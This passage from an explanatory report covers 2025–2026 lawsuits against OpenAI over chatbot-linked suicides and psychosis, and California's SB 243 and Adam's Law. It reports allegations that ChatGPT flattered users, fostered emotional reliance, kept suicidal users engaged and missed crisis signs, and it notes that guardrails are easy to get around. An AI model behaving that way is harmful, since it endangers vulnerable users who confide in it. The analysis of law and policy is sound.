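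In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later plaintiff tries to get around the problem by adding a claim of negligent undertaking. Under this rule, someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care. A company that chooses to scan for self-harm might therefore have to act sensibly on what it finds. The rule might also reward companies that never scan, which is one reason to prefer a statute that requires all companies to do so.

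Under product liability law, even a carefully made product can have a defective design if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits when a safer alternative was available. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes how the Shamblins use both tests. Crisis protocols are relevant as the safer alternative, and the Raines can argue that OpenAI had already built one in the refusal rule it allegedly dropped in 2024. For the separate claim of failure to warn, the plaintiffs must show that the maker knew or should have known about a danger that users would not have recognised, and that a warning would probably have made a difference.

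The assisted-suicide claims are based on a California criminal law that makes it an offence to deliberately aid or encourage someone's suicide. All four families who sued in November over a death rely on this offence to support a claim of negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a court presume a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. Because a chatbot cannot commit a crime, the families have to show that OpenAI or Altman made a decision with the intention of aiding or encouraging suicide. This is difficult because deliberately making a product engaging is very different from deciding to encourage a suicide.

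Only the Shamblins included involuntary manslaughter in their November claims. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes them as the first plaintiffs to accuse the company and its chief executive of it. The accusation is in one respect easier to prove, even though it sounds more extreme, because it requires only a very serious lack of care and no intention to cause death.

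### How a court could require a crisis protocol

Most of the complaints give little detail about how ChatGPT should behave. The Raines want an order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) seeks "reasonable safeguards" across all AI products, and Jacob Irwin's complaint makes the same request word for word. No judge could grant that in full, because an order in these cases would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

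According to The Express Tribune, the Shamblins want the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm, alert emergency contacts and display clear mental-health warnings. But ending a conversation abruptly can make a crisis worse, as Jane Doe conceded to the Senate. Alerting a contact may suit adults better, since they can choose the person. However, it works only for users who have named someone, and although a court can order OpenAI to offer the option, it cannot make users take it up.

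The legal basis for such an order would probably be California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, but if the practice cost them money or property, they can win an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

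OpenAI could also change its product to avoid paying damages again, or agree to changes in a settlement. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine case could change the whole industry, because a precedent about ChatGPT might apply to any chatbot. That is possible, but only if a case gets as far as a ruling that other courts would follow, which Garcia's did not.

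Even without a verdict, the suits may reveal facts that outside testers cannot get. The law firm K&L Gates observes in *AI Product Liability* (2026) that the Raines' pleadings focus on guardrails, crisis behaviour, and whether monitoring signals should have changed how the product behaved. During discovery, the family's lawyers can demand documents showing what OpenAI's internal flags on Adam's messages were for and who, if anyone, saw them.

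### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it expressed sympathy for the family but said their original complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats. It said its answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. It added in December that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the material sealed, so the public may eventually be able to judge which side has been more selective.

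OpenAI's most concrete factual claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex reported in *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. These claims help OpenAI answer the charge that it gave no warning, and they suggest that the chatbot was not the only thing that failed him. But the family can also accept the number and use it as evidence for their complaint that ChatGPT recognised the danger and kept talking.

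Causation is probably the plaintiffs' hardest problem. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. In California, a plaintiff can succeed by showing that the product was a substantial factor, even if illness, bereavement or other causes also contributed. Both sides are already arguing about the user's earlier life. Lawyers for several plaintiffs stress that the user had no history of mental illness, while OpenAI points to Adam's circumstances before and outside ChatGPT.

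The transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote and when, which is more evidence than most cases about suicide have, but not what the person would have done without it. Someone who was already planning suicide might have talked to ChatGPT about it because it was available.

In its answer, OpenAI also attributes the harm, wholly or partly, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by TechSpot. The company notes that its terms forbid users from seeking advice on suicide or self-harm. This is close to the defence Senator Blumenthal had in mind when he spoke of defective brakes.

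Misuse is a defence in product liability, but makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI can hardly call conversations about suicide unforeseeable, since it trained its models to handle them and has published an estimate of how common they are. The words "or partly" may matter more, because a jury can divide responsibility and reduce the damages accordingly.

Two further questions affect every claim in the coordinated cases: whether ChatGPT counts as a product, and whether punishing a company for words may restrict free speech. Courts have been reluctant to extend strict product liability to services or to ideas, such as bad advice in a book. The plaintiffs drafted their complaints with both questions in mind. They focus their criticism on ChatGPT's memory, flattery and constant availability, which look like design features, more than on any particular sentence it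 produced. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because the flattery does its harm through what it says.

It also affects which parts of a crisis protocol a court could comfortably order. Requiring ChatGPT never to discuss suicide regulates the content of a conversation, so it would be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than requiring OpenAI to alert an emergency contact, which regulates how OpenAI responds to a warning sign.

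Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, is less obviously useful to OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own replies. The company would have to argue that those replies came from someone else.

### The litigation up to December 2026

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' and the seven from November. Coordination puts cases from different courts before one judge, who can manage their evidence and legal arguments together but need not hold a single trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the first eight cases to require sworn evidence from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

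OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy's order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued first, and the order paused every case until a judge took over the whole group. In a statement that month, OpenAI said it expected the plaintiffs' lawyers to add new cases and asked people to reserve judgement, saying initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

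In April, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, made a narrower ruling in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself. The mother's estate is suing OpenAI separately. Seeborg let the son's case proceed because he doubted that the mother's would resolve it, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

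New plaintiffs continued to sue, including Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother who filed in a California state court on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT kept Alice engaged while her family did not know how badly she was suffering. Carrier seeks damages and a court order requiring reasonable safeguards.

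Three more suits from October show how varied the cases have become. Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced them together. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. His lawyers say Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that destroyed his hope of a good life.

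Habib's allegation poses a problem for anyone designing a crisis protocol because detection usually starts with what the user discloses, and a teenager discussing philosophy may disclose nothing that looks like suicidal ideation. His father raises a more basic objection, asking what purpose it serves to let the product talk to children at all.

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on 1 December. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

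In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that she had used its AI to plan her suicide, as Euronews reported in *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026). Google also faces claims over its past ties to Character.AI, but this suit concerns its own AI, so this time it cannot reply that the chatbot belongs to another company.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, guardrails that users can easily get around, and examples in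 which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it.

Accusing a company of misleading consumers avoids much of the argument about causation. The state generally has to prove that the company told consumers something false or deceptive, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. The eight attorneys general use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They filed separately, though, so judges in eight states may reach different conclusions about much the same text.

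## From California's first chatbot law to Adam's Law

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in September 2025, the month of the Senate hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. The campaign spent the next year seeking the stricter rules Newsom had vetoed, first through a ballot measure and then through Adam's Law.

### SB 243 and the split among its supporters

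SB 243, written by state senator Steve Padilla, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it online. These duties cover users of all ages. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so the law can cover ChatGPT however OpenAI markets it. Customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt.

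When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. A low number of referrals might mean that few users were in distress, or that the company's detector missed most of those who were.

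Megan Garcia had testified for the bill at several hearings. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she said companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to children or vulnerable people about suicide. The law requires a protocol and a referral, but it does not ban the subject or specify how often a protocol may fail. It was also not quite the first such law, since New York had enacted a similar one in May 2025.

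Several early supporters of SB 243 dropped their support before Newsom signed it. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew days before the final vote. Amendments had removed independent audits and added exemptions for video games and smart speakers. The paediatricians feared that the bill would make parents think their children were safe when they were not. Padilla replied that he wanted the strongest protections possible, but needed a legislature to pass them and a governor to sign them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had opposed the bill, came to support it.

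Companies' first reports are not due until 2027, so evidence on compliance is still indirect. The tests by Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots can easily meet the referral duty after a plain disclosure. The referrals ChatGPT missed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests are harder to interpret, because those tests covered more than suicidal thoughts and some of the misses would not have broken the law. A reply like Grok 4.3's, which combined crisis lines with validation, contains the required referral, but a protocol that allows such a reply fails at its main purpose.

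### The veto of AB 1064

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would instead have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, discouraging a child from seeking help, sexually explicit exchanges, and putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. The bill did not prescribe a procedure for a child already in crisis.

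Newsom said in his veto message that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors, who needed to learn how to use AI safely. CCIA had made much the same argument, giving the example of a chatbot that offered ordinary weight-loss tips to a user with an eating disorder. The company might be liable for encouraging the disorder, CCIA argued, even if the user had never mentioned it to the chatbot. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

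Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with the technology industry over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). She had argued that companies should make chatbots safe by design before releasing them to children.

Newsom was probably right about the bill's effect. By OpenAI's own measure, even its updated model gave some inadequate answers about suicide and self-harm that October. It is hard to see how any developer could have shown that its chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm. But for a group such as Common Sense Media, which wanted no AI companions for minors, a ban on products that could not pass the test was no reason for a veto.

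Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The disclosures Lima-Strong reviewed show less spending than that, though they are incomplete. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying, CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, reported $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. These sums cover many bills and leave out the final months of the fight and any spending by individual companies. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on political advertisements, over two dozen of which attacked AB 1064 as a threat to classrooms.

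### The ballot measure with OpenAI

Californians can put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with restrictions similar to those in AB 1064. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. On 9 January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

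The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or claiming to be sentient. To reach the deal, Common Sense Media dropped its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation, according to CalMatters (2026). The group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, presented the deal as a strategic way to get most of what he wanted by whatever political means were available.

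Other child-safety groups objected to the deal and to Steyer's negotiating it with OpenAI without the organisations that had fought for AB 1064 beside him. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy warned that the measure covered only "severe harms", which would leave out much emotional distress, and that it could exempt AI companies from stronger consumer laws. Padilla welcomed the merger as a breakthrough but thought the legislature should handle the issue, because a constitutional amendment would be hard to revise as the technology changed.

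Common Sense Media maintained that the measure would be the country's strongest law of its kind, whether voters or legislators passed it. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead. In a joint statement with the advocacy group Encode AI, Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision and said industry should not write its own rules for protecting children. Much of the measure survived in the bill that became Adam's Law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes as building on the abandoned initiative's framework.

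### What Adam's Law requires

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119 and named it after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in a statement released with *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | SB 1119 (Adam's Law) |
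|---|---|---|---|
| Users protected | All ages, with extra duties for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Main rule | No companion chatbot without a crisis protocol | No companion chatbot for children if it could foreseeably do listed harms | Crisis protocol, protective settings and reasonable measures against listed harms |
| Telling a parent | Not required | Not required | Optional in an imminent crisis; required after a known death or serious self-harm |
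| Outcome | In force since 1 January 2026 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Signed in September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 |

A company that admits children must have a documented crisis protocol with timely support inside the service and a clear referral to a hotline or text line. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or do both.

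The law lets a company respond to a credible threat of imminent self-harm by connecting the child to a helpline without telling a parent, although Padilla's office announced that it requires notice to a parent. The June 2026 draft was much stricter and required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. Under the final version, a company that notifies a parent must tell the child, and it may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm.

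The duty is firmer once a child has been harmed. If a company knows that a child "has died or engaged in serious self-harm based on" conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, where practicable, notify a parent. The wording does not make clear whether the conversations must have caused the harm or merely revealed it. The clause gives parents no new right to read the records, but it preserves their existing right to request a child's data. Garcia, who could not read her son's last messages, might still have had to fight for access to them.

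The law therefore only partly addresses what Matthew Raine described. If OpenAI had judged the threat to Adam imminent, it would have had to offer him more than a helpline number, but his parents might still not have been told.

By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can block access entirely for children under 16. These limits may matter more than the crisis protocol for a child who never says anything alarming, because they don't depend on detecting a crisis.

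Memory was a sensitive point for OpenAI. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns as well as support learning. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so OpenAI could probably continue to keep notes on earlier signs of danger.

Adam's Law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or flattering excessively. The list resembles AB 1064's, but the standard is much easier to meet. AB 1064's test was whether a chatbot could foreseeably do these things. Adam's Law lets a company release an imperfect chatbot to children as long as its precautions are reasonable, and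 courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

**Risk assessments and audits.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Existing products need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that, with an extra audit before any major update that the company's own assessment finds riskier for children. Auditors must describe the tests a company used to check its safeguards. The audits provide some of the outside scrutiny Common Sense Media wanted, but the public will see only a high-level summary, and the law does not require published error rates.

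Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm caused by breaches of certain duties, including those on the crisis protocol, default settings and measures against harmful replies. For emotional harm, they must show serious distress. This right to sue does not cover the audit rules or the duty to notify a parent after a death, but families keep any claims they have under other laws.

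Late amendments narrowed the families' right to sue, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly, and nobody has shown that Altman secured the changes. OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), is dated 28 August, the day of the amendments.

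Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a crisis protocol, default settings and limits on harmful replies start on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors, apparently from January. If so, neither law will require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027. SB 243's crisis referral requirement continues throughout for users of every age and remains the main protection for adults, who make up most of the users in the November 2025 lawsuits.

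### Congress and the other states

The two main bills in Congress correspond to different requests made at the September hearing. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act later that month. It would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue under federal product liability law, which is close to what Jane Doe wanted. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, which is closer to Garcia's request. Neither bill is mainly about crisis protocols, though the GUARD Act would also penalise companies whose chatbots encourage suicide.

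A House package in June 2026 and Senate committee votes in August advanced the issue, but OpenAI still cited "the absence of federal action" when it endorsed California's bill on 31 August.

States have moved faster. New York's law requires a safety protocol when a user of an AI companion discusses suicide, and a Colorado law passed in 2026 requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI. Companies have lobbied mainly over which products such laws cover. The Chamber of Progress, funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, argued that almost any AI tool would fit AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. A narrower definition would exclude homework tools but could also exclude ChatGPT.

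### Objections to the laws

Age checks affect adults too, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the GUARD Act partly for this reason, and Ambrose raised a similar objection for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Adam's Law offers a less intrusive method for apps, in which a phone's operating system passes on the user's age bracket, based on the age given when the account was set up. Checking ages is harder in browsers. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies without such a signal will have to follow regulations that, as proposed, allow facial analysis or government identification but not a user's own statement of age. A company can avoid checking ages by applying the children's protections to everyone, but then adults would face the two-hour limit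 too.

Crisis detection raises a second privacy problem, which better age checks would not solve. A company has to scan intimate conversations to notice a crisis, and Adam's Law requires it to keep some of them for years. The June draft would have made chatbots delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final version instead restricts what companies may do with the data and bans them from selling it. Bereaved families may need the saved conversations, but teenagers might be less willing to confide in a chatbot that keeps them.

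Notifying parents can also endanger a child whose parents are violent, or who has told a chatbot something the parents would punish. Adam's Law makes an exception for these cases, but the company has to recognise them, perhaps from a few messages. The helpline option gives the company a safer choice when it is unsure. The option also gives a cautious company a reason never to contact parents, even when they could help.

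The law's rules on what chatbots may write raise the same free-speech question as the lawsuits, and a court may find its ban on "excessive praise" too vague. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that ruling may not help much in defending California's law, because most of what chatbots produce is lawful for children to read. California's legislators made the provisions severable, so the crisis protocol could survive if a court struck down the ban on excessive praise.

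Businesses object mainly to cost and complexity. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the March draft "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended. By July its coalition still complained that the duties were too prescriptive, while TechNet objected to the overlap with SB 243. Removing SB 243's separate rules for minors seems to address much of TechNet's objection. The American Innovators Network said start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. Legislators responded by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. Small firms still have to assess risks, check ages and run a crisis protocol, which is reasonable if their chatbots can harm a child as much as a large company's can.

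Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, since even the definition of a companion chatbot differs between New York and California. Steyer answers that California effectively sets the national standard. The two newest laws may at least be compatible on age checks, since Eichen and Leong expect Colorado's draft rules to accept largely the same methods as California's.
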